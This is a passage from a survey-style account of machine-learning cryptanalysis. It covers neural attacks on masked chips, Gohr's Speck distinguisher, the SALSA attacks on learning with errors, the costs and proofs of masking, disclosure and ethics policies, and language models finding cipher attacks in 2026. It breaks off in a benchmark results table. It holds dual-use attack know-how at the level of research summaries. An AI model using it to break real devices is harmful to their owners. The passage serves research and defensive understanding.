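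The team plotted values from the network's first layer and found a grid with about nine steps in each direction, matching the possible counts of ones, from zero to eight. Each direction seemed to represent one share. To check this, they fixed one share's value at the position for zero ones. An all-zero share leaves the other unchanged under XOR, so the network's output should then depend only on the other share, and it did. They could then estimate the number of ones in each share for individual traces, although neither the team nor the network had received the masks.

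They used these estimates to search the original traces for the moments when each share leaked, and found one leak when the chip loaded the mask. This gives a designer a specific operation to change, which is more useful than a failed test.

The method has limits as a general laboratory tool. It needs a network that has already recovered part of the key, and the analyst still has to find the pattern by eye. Karayalçin and colleagues used small, simple networks and expect similar results with convolutional ones. The method could also help an attacker because, as they note, recovering the rest of the key takes significantly less effort once the masks for one key byte are known.

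## Neural networks against ciphers and lattice problems, 2019 to 2025

A neural network attacking a chip can use the chip's physical leaks. Attacking the cipher itself is much harder, because the network gets only messages and their encrypted versions. Researchers began trying this on weakened ciphers in 2019 and on the lattice problem behind many post-quantum schemes in 2022.

### Why a good cipher should be unlearnable

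In *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (1991), Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, called machine learning and cryptanalysis "sister fields". Each key gives a different function from messages to encrypted text, so an attacker finds the key by using examples of inputs and outputs to work out which function the victim is using. A learning program does much the same when it looks for a function that fits labelled photographs.

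Rivest pointed out that ciphers don't normally allow good approximations. With a full-strength cipher, a key with one wrong bit gives results as useless as a key with every bit wrong, so training has no partial success to improve on. By contrast, a program that recognises 80% of cats is already useful, and small adjustments can take it to 81%.

Theorists had already made this idea precise. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali assumed that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. From these, they showed how to build functions that are quick to compute with the key, but that no efficient program without the key can tell from random ones, even if it chooses the inputs. No efficient program can learn such a function either, because predicting its outputs better than chance would distinguish it from a random one. Designers want a block cipher to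 behave like this, though nobody has proved that AES or any other practical cipher does.

Rivest also drew advice for designers from learning theory. For example, a program can learn a formula made of AND, OR and NOT from random examples if each input appears only once in the formula. A designer who uses a secret formula to scramble a stream of bits should therefore use each input several times. Rivest stressed that these suggestions were speculative and untested.

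Most cryptographers remained doubtful about neural networks. In his talk *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Gohr (2019), a researcher at Germany's BSI, quoted a 2015 edition of Schneier's textbook, which described neural networks as unsuited to "the high-entropy, seemingly random world of cryptography". That may well be true of a complete cipher, but after only a few rounds a cipher's output still contains patterns, and Gohr had trained a network to find them.

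### Gohr's attack on Speck

His target was Speck32/64, the smallest of a family of ciphers that the NSA published in 2013 for small processors. It encrypts 32-bit blocks with a 64-bit key in 22 rounds, each made up of bit rotations, an addition and XORs.

Gohr's network is a distinguisher based on differential cryptanalysis, the method that IBM and the NSA once kept secret. It receives two encrypted blocks and has to decide whether they come from messages that differ in one particular bit or from unrelated messages. The two cases are equally likely, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

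Gohr compared the neural network with a strong classical method, which uses a table of how often the chosen input difference leads to each possible output difference. This distinguisher looks up the difference between the two encrypted blocks and labels them "related" if that difference is more likely than it would be by chance.

| Rounds | Table of differences | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
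| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% |

Ordinary training failed for the eight-round network, so Gohr trained it in stages. The network's lead over the table is only about twice the reported margin of error.

Even a small lead is useful because an attacker can add up the evidence from many pairs, as in a side-channel attack. The attacker guesses the key for the last round, undoes that round and gives the results to the network. If the guess is right, the results are the output of a cipher with one round fewer, which the network recognises more easily. Gohr tested this on nine rounds in 1,000 trials of 64 message pairs each. The right round key ranked first among 65,536 candidates in 35.8% of trials with the network and 13% with the table.

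Gohr then extended the attack to 11 rounds. If an attacker uses a wrong key to undo only a single round, the network's scores depend on which of the key's bits are wrong. A wrong key can therefore provide information about the right one, although cryptanalysts often assume it can't. Gohr's program used the scores to choose which keys to try next, and needed millions of times fewer trial decryptions than the best earlier attack.

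The attack took an average of 15 minutes on one thread of a desktop processor, equivalent to about 2³⁸ encryptions. The previous record, set by Itai Dinur in 2014, was about 2⁴⁶ encryptions with a similar number of chosen messages. Gohr estimated the improvement at about 200-fold.

Gohr's attack greatly reduced the computation needed to break 11 rounds of Speck, but it did not reach more rounds than earlier attacks. Dinur had also described attacks on 12, 13 and 14 rounds, although the last would take about 2⁶³ operations, hardly better than trying all 2⁶⁴ keys. Gohr's attack left the cipher's other 11 rounds as a safety margin. The result was surprising because a network had outperformed specialists on a cipher they had studied closely for six years.

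### What the network had learned

As with networks that attack chips, a high score alone doesn't show a designer what to fix. Gohr had found one clue by XORing both encrypted blocks with the same random value, which preserves the difference between them but hides everything else. A network that used only the difference could not distinguish altered pairs from unaltered ones, but his five-round network classified them correctly 70.7% of the time without further training. It was therefore using information that the table left out.

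Benamira, Gerault and colleagues worked out what this was in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (2021). They took the related pairs that the five-round network was most confident about and used the known keys to undo one or two rounds. After three rounds, 12 of the 32 bits of the difference nearly always had the same values. About 88% of related pairs fit this pattern, and the network correctly classified over 99% of those. It had apparently learned to infer what had happened inside the cipher two rounds earlier.

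The team then built a distinguisher without machine learning. It undoes the last round with each of the 4,096 possible values of the relevant key bits, looks up the resulting differences in a table, and averages the results. Its accuracy was 92.98% for five rounds, 78.79% for six and 60.28% for seven. The first two figures match those of Gohr's network, and the third is a little lower. On five rounds, the two methods gave the same answer for 97.6% of pairs.

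So the network had probably combined known kinds of cryptanalysis better than people had, rather than discovering a new kind. Once people understood how it did this, they could do almost as well without it. The explanation also showed designers a specific process they could try to speed up. In Speck, carries from the addition make some bits of the difference unpredictable, but the rotations take three or four rounds to spread this unpredictability across the block.

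Gohr's choice of input difference was also surprising. Cryptanalysts normally look for the difference with the most likely path through all the rounds. For five rounds of Speck, that path has a probability of 2⁻⁹, but a network trained with that difference was only 75.85% accurate. The best path for Gohr's difference had a probability of 2⁻¹³, but his difference was the most predictable over the first three or four rounds. A designer who checks only the most likely full path could therefore miss the difference that helps a network most.

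Benamira and colleagues suggested using networks to screen new ciphers, since designers propose more of them than cryptanalysts have time to examine. A network can look for patterns without a detailed mathematical model of the design, but it can also miss them, so a cipher that passes still needs the usual analysis. On three rounds of a miniature AES with 16-bit blocks, a network reached 61.0% accuracy and a simple table 62.3%. On a version with 32-bit blocks, the team's networks learned nothing significant.

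### Results on larger ciphers

Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues report in *Survey* (2025) that 238 works had cited Gohr's paper by February 2025. A 2024 version of the survey collected the best published distinguishers. The table below gives some that classify one pair of encrypted blocks at a time.

| Cipher | Full number of rounds | Rounds reached | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speck, 64-bit blocks | 27 | 8 | 53.7% |
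| Speck, 128-bit blocks | 34 | 10 | 59.3% |
| Simon, 32-bit blocks | 32 | 11 | 51.8% |
| Simon, 128-bit blocks | 72 | 20 | 50.7% |
| PRESENT | 31 | 9 | 50.9% |
| GIFT-128 | 40 | 7 | 55.4% |
| Ascon's permutation | 12 | 4 | 50.7% |

Simon is another family of NSA ciphers, and PRESENT and GIFT are ciphers for small devices. Ascon won NIST's competition for lightweight cryptography in 2023. At best, the networks reached a third of each cipher's rounds or slightly more.

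Key-recovery attacks usually cover more rounds than the distinguishers they contain, because the attacker can add rounds before and after the distinguisher. By 2023 a neural attack on Speck32/64 had reached 14 rounds, the same number as Dinur's attack. Another neural attack broke 10 of the 16 rounds of DES. Biham and Shamir's original method covers all 16 but needs an impractical amount of data.

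Some published results are much more dramatic but probably wrong. Gerault and colleagues reject a claim to distinguish the full version of GIFT-64 with over 90% accuracy, because it came without the strong evidence such an extraordinary result needs. Another team claimed to distinguish seven rounds of a GIFT variant, based on 64.87% accuracy on the training data. Their network scored 50.02% on new data, so it had only memorised its examples. Other teams gave the network dozens of encrypted blocks at once, which raises the accuracy but makes the results hard to compare. No study had shown that a network learns anything from a batch that it couldn't learn from single pairs.

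Screening ciphers with neural networks did make progress. In *An Assessment of Differential-Neural Distinguishers* (2022), Gohr, Gregor Leander and Patrick Neumann showed how to adapt the networks to several ciphers automatically. Another group's program produced distinguishers for seven designs and matched Gohr's accuracy on Speck32/64. A cipher designer can now run such tests without expertise in machine learning.

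### Learning with errors

Many lattice-based schemes, including ML-KEM, rely on a problem called learning with errors. The secret s is a list of n numbers, where n is called the dimension. Anyone may see many samples, each consisting of a random list a and a result

b = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + e (mod q).

Here e is a small random error, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q, like hours on a clock. The attacker has to find s.

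In this invented example, q is 17 and the secret is (1, 0, 1). The attacker sees only the first and fourth columns.

| a | Exact result | Error | b | Error implied by the wrong guess (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 11, 9) | 14 | 1 | 15 | −1 |
| (12, 3, 8) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| (7, 16, 2) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| (15, 6, 14) | 12 | 1 | 13 | −8 |

Checking a guess is easy, since the right secret implies small errors in every row and a wrong one soon implies a large error. A secret made of three numbers, each 0 or 1, allows only eight guesses, but one made of 128 allows 2¹²⁸. Without the errors, the attacker could find the secret with school algebra.

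Classical attacks combine samples. Adding the first two rows gives a = (17, 14, 17) and b = 17, which leave remainders of (0, 14, 0) and 0 when divided by 17. If the middle secret number were 1, the remainder for b would be close to 14, so the secret number must be 0. This small example takes one step, but in hundreds of dimensions, useful combinations are hard to find, and the errors add up until they hide the answer. Cryptographers call the search for good combinations lattice reduction.

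### The SALSA attacks

Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022), from Meta and several universities, tried a different approach in *SALSA*. They noted that machine learning copes well with noisy data. Without the remainder step, finding s would be linear regression, or fitting a straight line in many dimensions. The remainder step makes the problem much harder, because a tiny change in a can make b jump from 16 to 0.

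They trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict b from a. The secret is the same in every sample, so a network that predicts well must have captured some information about it. The team then tested each position of the secret, for example by giving the network a list with one large number in that position and otherwise zeros. A large prediction suggests a 1 in that position, and a small one suggests a 0. They then checked the whole guess against the samples. In one setting, the errors implied by the right secret had a standard deviation of about 3, compared with 72.5 for a wrong one.

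To learn multiplication by a single unknown number, the networks needed 10 to 50 times as many examples as there were possible inputs, so a list of answers would have been more efficient. With unrestricted secrets, they failed above two dimensions. The attack worked in 30 to 128 dimensions only when the secret was binary (only zeros and ones) and sparse (mostly zeros).

Sparse secrets are much easier to search for. If exactly three of a secret's 128 numbers are 1 and the rest are 0, there are only 341,376 possible secrets.

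According to *NoMod* (2025), a later version, SALSA PICANTE, used lattice reduction to produce far more training data from the available samples, and SALSA VERDE improved that step and handled other kinds of secret. The series reached dimension 350 and then 512 in 2023, and 1,024 in 2024, but the secrets in the largest tests were still sparse.

The attacks do not apply to ML-KEM's smallest version, even though it has dimension 512, because its secret numbers range from −3 to 3 and most of them are not zero. The researchers did not claim to have broken it. They argue that sparse secrets are worth studying because some designers want to use them, mainly for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Wenger and colleagues cite HEAAN, a homomorphic scheme of dimension 32,768 with only 64 nonzero secret numbers. Nolte, Malhou and colleagues (2024),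 in *The Cool and the Cruel*, add that sparse binary secrets were under consideration for a homomorphic encryption standard.

Sparse secrets are worth attacking because they make a scheme faster, and somebody has to find out how much they reduce its security. Whether neural networks are the best way to do so is a separate question.

### The comparison with classical attacks

*The Cool and the Cruel* presented an attack, from the same research programme, that needs no neural network. After lattice reduction, some positions in the samples still contain large numbers while others contain small ones, like the 14 and the zeros in the example above. The attacker guesses the secret numbers in the large ("cruel") positions by brute force, then uses statistics to work out those in the small ("cool") positions.

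In 2025 Emily Wenger and others compared the attacks on secrets that had 11 to 25 nonzero numbers. Cool and Cruel came first, SALSA second, and the primal attack, a long-established classical method, last.

Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues (2026) disputed nearly all of this in *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE*, which first circulated in 2025 and appeared at Eurocrypt in May 2026. They showed that Cool and Cruel was a version of an attack that Martin Albrecht had published in 2017. They also concluded that SALSA's network, which trains on the same reduced samples, appears to carry out the same type of attack implicitly. On this account, lattice reduction completes much of the attack before the network receives any data.

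They also argued that the benchmark had run the primal attack with poor settings. On one of its test problems, their own version recovered the secret in five of six attempts, within six hours, on a server with one graphics processor. Cool and Cruel had succeeded in two of ten attempts and needed at least 28.1 hours on a cluster with 256 graphics processors. Each of the cluster's processors was an older, slower model than the server's, but far less than 256 times slower.

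The results were closer on a smaller problem of dimension 128, where the team ran both methods on the same machine. The primal attack succeeded in all ten trials and Cool and Cruel in eight. In *Cool + Cruel = Dual*, a talk about the work, Kirshanova made the milder claim that the classical attack took about as long and needed fewer samples. Karenin and colleagues added a practical advantage: analysts know how to choose settings for the primal attack on a new problem, but not for Cool and Cruel.

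These experiments did not test SALSA directly. But SALSA had already ranked below Cool and Cruel in the 2025 benchmark, so there is little reason to think it beats a well-run classical attack. A designer checking whether a sparse secret is safe should probably start with the classical attack.

Neither side thought the tests threatened existing schemes, although Karenin and colleagues said the tests' settings came close to those of efficient homomorphic encryption. There is little sign that SALSA itself led designers to change anything. Some still propose secrets with only 22 or 24 nonzero numbers and compensate with large dimensions. ML-KEM had never used sparse secrets, so its designers had none to remove.

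Shafran, Malach and colleagues wrote in *Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?* (2024) that it was still somewhat unclear how far machine learning could outperform classical cryptanalysis, and this was still unclear at the end of 2025. Until then, people had designed the attacks and trained a network to do one part of the work. Gohr, for instance, considered manual cryptanalysis crucial to his result, since he had to choose what the network should learn and build the key search around it. In 2026, language models began to devise attacks themselves, including the July attacks on HAWK and reduced-round AES.

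## Why attacks are easier to publish than defences

Most of the results described so far are attacks, although many came from people who design or test secure products. An attack is easier to demonstrate than a defence, and often easier to build and to discuss in public. This doesn't mean that researchers publish more attacks than defences, or that defences always fail. Masking, the most thoroughly studied defence against side-channel attacks, is supported by a mathematical proof.

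### Where the imbalance comes from

Suppose two teams study the same chip. One recovers the key from 2,000 traces, and anyone can check the key by decrypting a message with it. The other records a million traces and finds nothing. Reviewers can still ask whether the second team would have found the key with a better probe, a different neural network or two million traces. Bronchain (2022) similarly notes in *Worst-case side-channel security* that trying out attacks in a laboratory doesn't show whether a chip would resist an attacker with more measurements or computing power than the tester. Cryptographers usually want a guarantee that covers every strategy within given limits on those resources.

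Attackers also have better materials. Someone with a new attack can run it on public recordings such as ASCAD and report how many traces it needs. A new defence changes the traces, so its designer has to build it and record new ones, and a defence in hardware may need a new chip. Designers can reduce this work by using reprogrammable chips, and Galli (2026) released an open platform for doing so in *Deep Learning Against Obfuscation*. But protected designs are often hard to find, as Dubrova's team discovered with Kyber.

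The remaining obstacle to publishing defences is confidentiality. When power analysis appeared, the industry had no good formal solution, so it combined several countermeasures with some secrecy, according to *Lessons From the Past, Challenges for the Future* (Standaert, Malkin and Yung, 2022). Vendors still tend to keep their countermeasures and evaluation reports confidential. A defence that works well in a bank card may therefore leave no public record, while an outsider who breaks it can publish the attack.

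### Counting attacks and defences

If this argument is right, attack papers may outnumber defence papers, but no good count exists. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues searched 25 years of papers from the four leading security conferences for ethics keywords. They also tried to make a keyword list for attack research, but gave up because there were too many relevant chapters, on too many subjects.

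Released code and data give a rough idea of the balance between attacks and defences in one field. The International Association for Cryptologic Research's *Transactions on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems 2025* lists 31 papers with public code or data in the journal's first three issues of that year. Judging by their titles, nine concern attacks or tools for attacks, six concern defences, one concerns both, and 15 concern neither. Most of those 15 are fast implementations or new schemes, though two of the 15 could count as defences because they aim to stop running times from revealing secrets. The prize for the best release went to an attack on Kyber. The sample is small and leaves out papers with no public code or data, but attacks don't seem to crowd out other work in it.

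Published breaks are a poor measure of how often defences fail, because a researcher who tries to break a defence and fails will probably not write a paper about it. Failed defences, such as the Interpose PUF, which lasted less than a year, and D-MUX, which lasted not much longer, are therefore easier to find than those that survived. Some defences do have good records. The tables in DES held up when outsiders rediscovered the attack that IBM had designed them to resist, and AES has lasted more than 20 years.

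Some organisers seem to think defence needs encouragement. USENIX, which runs one of the four leading conferences, offers a Meta-funded prize for work that makes the internet more secure, especially through prevention and defence. Winners must provide a working prototype. The 2026 call for papers for HotSoS, a smaller conference, excluded cryptography and offensive security.

### What masking costs each side

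Masking is the best counterexample to the claim that nobody can prove a defence works. The designer can make an attack harder by adding shares, but this has a cost, mainly because of multiplication. To multiply a secret bit a, split into a₁ and a₂, by a secret bit b, split into b₁ and b₂, the chip has to compute four products:

(a₁ ⊕ a₂)(b₁ ⊕ b₂) = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂

With n shares, each multiplication requires n² products, and the standard method also uses n(n − 1)/2 fresh random bits to keep the results from revealing the secret. Six shares therefore require 36 products and 15 random bits. XOR takes much less work because the chip can handle each pair of shares separately, so a cipher with few multiplications is easier to protect.

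The attacker's problem is that errors build up. Suppose an attacker can read each one-bit share from a trace with probability p of being right, and combines the readings with XOR to guess the secret bit. If there are two shares, the guess is right when both readings are right or both are wrong. At p = 0.55, this happens with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, hardly better than tossing a coin. In general, with an edge of e = 2p − 1, the probability of a correct guess from n shares is

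(1 + eⁿ)/2.

Detecting such a small bias takes about 1/e²ⁿ traces. The table below compares two chips. The attacker reads each share correctly 55% of the time on the noisy chip and 90% of the time on the quiet one.

| Shares | Products per multiplication | Traces needed, noisy chip | Traces needed, quiet chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 10,000 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 million | 4 |
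| 4 | 16 | 100 million | 6 |
| 6 | 36 | 1 trillion | 15 |

This model is simplified, but its starting point is realistic. According to slides from the company CryptoExperts, an attack on unprotected software takes fewer than a hundred traces, and one on hardware takes a few hundred or a few thousand. On the noisy chip, going from one share to six multiplies the designer's work for each multiplication by 36 and the attacker's work by ten billion. An attacker who recorded 1,000 traces per second would need about 32 years. On the quiet chip, the attacker's work rises only about ninefold, which is less than the increase in the designer's work.

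Masure's *Prouff & Rivain's Security Proof of Masking, Revisited* presents a simulation in which a value is split into two to six shares. Given enough noise, each added share reduces the leaked information by a constant factor. Masure and Standaert's *Prouff & Rivain's Formal Security Proof of Masking, Revisited* proves a limit on what an attacker can learn from a whole block cipher, not just from one split value. An older proof needed the noise to grow with the number of values a piece of data can take (256 for a byte in AES), which was far too much for a real chip. Masure and Standaert say their proof is the first to give useful guarantees with a reasonable number of shares and amount of noise.

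### When the proof doesn't apply

Bronchain lists two assumptions behind such proofs. The shares must leak independently, and each must be noisy enough.

Independence can fail when a secret byte has two shares and the processor overwrites one with the other. The bits that flip are those where the shares differ, which are the 1s in the secret byte, so the chip's power use reveals how many 1s the byte has. Programmers can avoid this by clearing the memory in between, but processors can also mix values in other ways. *A Tale of Resilience* tested masked AES software on two microcontrollers and found that the processor's parallel features allowed attacks even on code that resisted leaks from overwriting.

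Getting enough noise is a problem on many ordinary chips. Bronchain and Standaert (2021), in *Breaking Masked Implementations with Many Shares on 32-bit Software Platforms*, attacked masked AES software on two common small processors, the ARM Cortex-M0 and Cortex-M3. With six shares on the M0, they needed fewer than 10 traces and a search through about 2³² keys. This result is slightly worse for the designer than the one for the quiet chip in the table, partly because they combined many leaks from each trace. They concluded that masking is close to ineffective on that processor. The M3 was harder to attack, needing 1,000 traces with five shares and a search through 2⁴⁴ keys, which would take about five hours at a billion keys per second.

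A designer with a quiet chip can add more shares, find a noisier chip or combine masking with other defences. Journault and Standaert (2017), in *Very High Order Masking*, ran AES with 32 shares on a 32-bit processor, but found it hard to judge how secure the result was. By the simple formula above, 32 shares need 1,024 products per multiplication. Bronchain instead proposes shuffling the order of operations inside the masked multiplications, so that masking amplifies both the noise and the uncertainty from shuffling. This seems a better use of the designer's resources than adding shares when the chip can't be changed.

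The proofs can also contain mistakes. Masure and Standaert's paper appeared at Crypto 2023, a leading conference, with two flaws that other researchers later found. Masure and Standaert corrected one theorem, changing what it stated. They also removed a separate section, which the rest of the paper did not depend on, because it "did not look fixable". The corrected proof still assumes that replacing the random shares with fresh ones leaks nothing, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

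A proof gives defenders assurance that testing can't, but an evaluator still has to measure the chip's noise and check that the shares leak independently. The usual leak test checks only for independence, so a chip with little noise can pass it and still be easy to attack.

### Defences that use machine learning

A small, carefully chosen change to a photograph can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. *Adversarial Attack Based Countermeasures against Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks* (2020) uses this weakness against attackers. The compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, adds extra instructions whose power use is meant to mislead the attacker's neural network. The designers worked out which instructions to add and where, and reported that the protected program resisted two types of neural network as well as template attacks.

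Any such defence is hardest to make work against an attacker who knows about it. Fooling a network trained on the unprotected program would show little about the defence's strength, because an attacker with a copy of the protected device can train on traces that already contain the misleading noise. The network may learn to ignore added instructions that are always the same, while instructions that vary at random resemble the random delays chip makers have used for years.

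Two related defences, random delays and the D-MUX chip lock, each resisted an ordinary neural network but failed once researchers trained or designed a network with the defence in mind. In both cases, resistance to an attack that predated the defence, or did not account for it, provided almost no evidence that the defence was secure.

Galli ran a better test by developing both attacks and defences. Owl is an attack that uses deep learning to realign traces from chips whose clock speed keeps changing. Rabbit is a defensive circuit that changes the clock speed at random in fine steps. It strongly resisted the advanced attacks Galli tried and did not slow the system down. Changing the clock speed was the most robust of the methods the project examined for disguising a chip's signals. These results are reasonably good evidence for the defence, though outsiders may think of attacks that Rabbit's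 designers did not.

Machine learning probably helps defenders more before a product goes on sale. A designer can train a network to detect a leak, then locate the operation responsible and change it. An attacker then can't recover that information by training a better network, because it is no longer in the trace. But the designer has to find every important leak, since an attacker needs only one that remains.

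### Telling the vendor, and how long to wait

Researchers who use coordinated disclosure commonly wait 90 days before publishing software flaws. NinjaLab gave the companies behind the Titan security key 98 days, and the researchers who broke the Megamos car-key cipher allowed about nine months, which a court then extended.

Conferences now enforce notice to vendors to some extent. For the 2026 Symposium on Security and Privacy, IEEE required authors to notify vendors by the deadline for replying to reviewers. In the first round, that deadline was 25 August 2025. Final versions were due by 17 October and the organisers published them immediately afterwards, so an author who notified the vendor on the last permitted day could have given less than eight weeks' notice. The 2027 rules keep the same notification deadline and allow longer delays only in exceptional situations. ACNS, a conference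 on applied cryptography and network security, has adapted its rule from IEEE's.

USENIX was stricter for 2026. It expected authors to report a flaw as soon as they discovered it, unless they had a convincing reason to wait, and warned that it might reject papers that broke this rule. It reasoned that criminals may find the same flaw independently, so keeping quiet also puts users at risk. Authors could report a flaw that affected many organisations through a coordinating body such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA. They could also ask USENIX to hold back an accepted paper until the conference opened in August 2026, about seven months after the first round's final versions were due.

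Delaying publication by extra months helps if the maker can send out an update, but it helps much less with a chip whose software is sealed, as in the Titan keys, or with a car already on the road. The maker can use the time to redesign the next model, warn customers or offer replacements, but publication will still expose anyone who keeps the old device. A longer delay protects those owners from some thieves but denies them the information they need to replace it. Since no repair will come, a short, fixed delay makes more sense for these products than an open-ended one.

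These rules are also written for cases where there is a particular flaw and someone to tell about it. A better way of training networks on traces may make thousands of products easier to attack without revealing a new fault in any of them. In its guidelines for 2026, USENIX recognised this problem and mentioned methods for finding software flaws faster, which both attackers and defenders can use. But it told authors only to think broadly about good and bad effects, from choosing a project to publishing it. IEEE similarly expects papers on "new modes of attack" to discuss in detail whether and how others could use them for harm. Authors therefore have to discuss the risks of dual-use methods, but have no set waiting period before publishing them.

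### Ethics rules in 2025 and 2026

Security conferences took up research ethics fairly recently. Hantke and colleagues found that USENIX Security first mentioned it in its call for papers in 2013, in a single sentence. IEEE and USENIX set up ethics committees in 2022. Several people interviewed for the study linked this trend to a paper that IEEE had accepted for 2021, for which researchers had deliberately submitted faulty code to the Linux operating system without permission. The committees can recommend rejecting a paper, but the conference chairs decide.

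In 2025, USENIX Security began requiring an ethics section in every paper. This surprised many authors, and organisers rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. The rejections therefore reflect missed instructions more than unethical research. USENIX kept the requirement for 2026. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) drops the requirement for 2027 but still strongly encourages an ethics section. Under the new rules, most cases should need only limited analysis, with serious effort reserved for research that poses new or substantial risks.

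ACM's *Call for Papers* for its 2026 Conference on Computer and Communications Security required an ethics section only for papers that raised ethical concerns, such as those analysing real-world flaws. IACR's *CHES 2026*, the call for the main conference on secure hardware, invites attacks and countermeasures under the same heading and has no ethics or disclosure rule of its own.

| Conference | Ethics section | Code and data |
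|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | required | required, or explain why not |
| USENIX Security 2027 | strongly encouraged | required, or explain why not |
| IEEE Security and Privacy 2026 | required, even if it only says "None" | strongly encouraged |
| ACM CCS 2026 | required if there are concerns | required, or explain why not |
| CHES 2026 | no rule in the call | encouraged |

It is hard to know whether any of this prevents harm. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers, some of whom warned that too many rules would encourage empty compliance, including ethics sections written by language models. Hantke and colleagues recommend more education and consistent rules across conferences. USENIX's guidelines for 2026 went further in principle than most rules, stating that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research or not to publish it.

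### Releasing code, models and data

Conferences increasingly expect authors to release code and data so that other researchers can check their results. In its call for artefacts (the code, data and other materials behind a paper), USENIX said it would reject accepted papers whose authors withheld these without a satisfactory reason. It gave zero-day exploits, which use flaws the vendor has not yet fixed, as an example of what authors might withhold for ethical reasons. The main 2026 call also let authors hold back attack tools until defences were in place. For 2027, USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to release material publicly, but still wants reviewers to see it if possible.

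The risks depend on what authors release. Traces recorded from a practice board, with a key the researchers chose, don't expose anyone's secrets. Attack code is more useful to a criminal, but adapting it to a commercial product still takes skill and measurements. A trained model for a commercial chip could be the riskiest, because an attacker who has it might not need to find a device with a known key. How much it helps depends on whether the model works on other copies of the chip, which is often uncertain. Authors could reasonably publish their traces and method while withholding a model that works on products in use.

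Researchers release a lot of their work. IACR's archive has a page for Bronchain and Standaert's attack on many-share masking, and Galli published two datasets of traces along with the attack and defence tools. The organisers of OPTIMIST, a 2025 workshop, wanted common interfaces and tools so that laboratories could reproduce each other's tests.

Openness rules can make it harder for defenders in industry to publish. An academic who attacks a practice board can usually release everything, while a chip maker with a confidential countermeasure may be able to release almost nothing. The 2026 ACM rules let authors explain why they can't share something, but reviewers may mark a paper down if they can't evaluate its main claim and the reason is unconvincing. That is fair to readers, who would otherwise have to take the company's word, but it adds to the disadvantage for companies with confidential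 defences.

### Open or closed evaluation

Keeping a chip's design secret forces attackers to spend time finding out how the chip works, and Common Criteria gives a product credit for this when rating the difficulty of an attack. Publishing the design removes that delay for every attacker and may also help competitors. A maker whose products need to resist thieves for only a few years might reasonably want to keep the design secret.

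Critics reply that this advantage is hard to measure and may not last. A chip may stay in use for many years after it is certified, and its owner usually can't update the hardware when attacks improve. *High (Physical) Security & Lightweight (Symmetric) Cryptography* (Standaert, 2016) had already listed open designs as a requirement for high physical security.

The best test case is the attack on ANSSI's masked and shuffled AES software, which would have been much harder without the source code. In *Side-Channel Countermeasures' Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations*, Bronchain and Standaert (2019) attributed the weakness to the chip producing too little side-channel noise, not to flaws in ANSSI's design. They expected that strong security on such devices would need many more masking shares.

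This result partly supports secrecy, because hiding the code would have slowed down an attacker. But hiding it would also have handicapped the testing laboratory, and customers would have relied on any mistake it missed. Bronchain's comparison of profiled attacks weakens the case for secrecy. Knowing the random masks greatly reduced the number of practice traces needed, but attacks with and without this knowledge became equivalent as the number of practice traces grew very large. On that evidence, hiding the masks makes an attacker work harder but doesn't limit what the attacker can eventually learn.

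A maker can give a laboratory full access without publishing the design, by showing evaluators the code and letting them set the keys and random values. This fixes the laboratory's main handicap, but customers still have to trust its skill, and other researchers can't spot what it missed. The two errors in Masure and Standaert's proof were found because outsiders could read it.

Standaert and colleagues suggest that researchers openly test building blocks, such as a masked version of AES, against the strongest attacks they can devise. Certification laboratories would then check that a product combining these blocks is still secure. Companies could keep parts of their products confidential while relying on publicly tested defences, much as they already rely on publicly tested ciphers. Chip makers would also have to choose, and sometimes pay for, designs that their competitors can use too.

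## Language models find new attacks on ciphers, July 2026

Gohr's network and SALSA learned from many samples of a cipher's data. A language model can instead start from the cipher's published description, read earlier attacks, suggest a new one, write and run a program to test it, and draft the paper. Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, calls the older approach "ML cryptanalysis" and the newer one "AI cryptanalysis" in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). Saarinen credits the recent progress partly to step-by-step reasoning, the use of mathematical software, and training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

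On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased version of its language model Claude, had found with little human guidance. One weakened the signature scheme HAWK, and the other was a faster attack on reduced-round AES. According to the company, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier.

### A benchmark of 191 schemes

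Anthropic and several universities released a benchmark at the same time so that other researchers could measure how well language models do cryptanalysis. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 191 schemes, most of them unsuccessful entries in four NIST competitions. The schemes belong to six families: block ciphers, hash functions, digital signatures, public-key encryption, methods for agreeing on keys, and authenticated encryption, which hides a message and reveals whether anyone has altered it.

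Tier 1 contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes, nearly all without a published attack fast enough to run. The models tried to break these at full strength and in three weakened versions, such as ones with fewer rounds. A third tier, the challenge set, contains seven of the Tier 2 ciphers, including AES and Speck, with just enough rounds removed that a theoretical attack exists but would take at least 2⁶⁰ operations.

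The model receives the scheme's source code and can send queries to a separate program that holds the secrets. It has to submit an attack program, which the benchmark runs again with new secrets. The benchmark can check directly whether an attack recovers a key or forges a message. Some attacks only have to tell two cases apart, and guessing would be right half the time, so the benchmark requires at least 17 correct answers out of 20. Guessing would reach that score about 0.1% of the time.

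Each model had two hours per attempt and two attempts at each task. The table shows how many schemes it broke.

| Model | Tier 1 (of 49) | Tier 2, any version | Tier 2, full strength |
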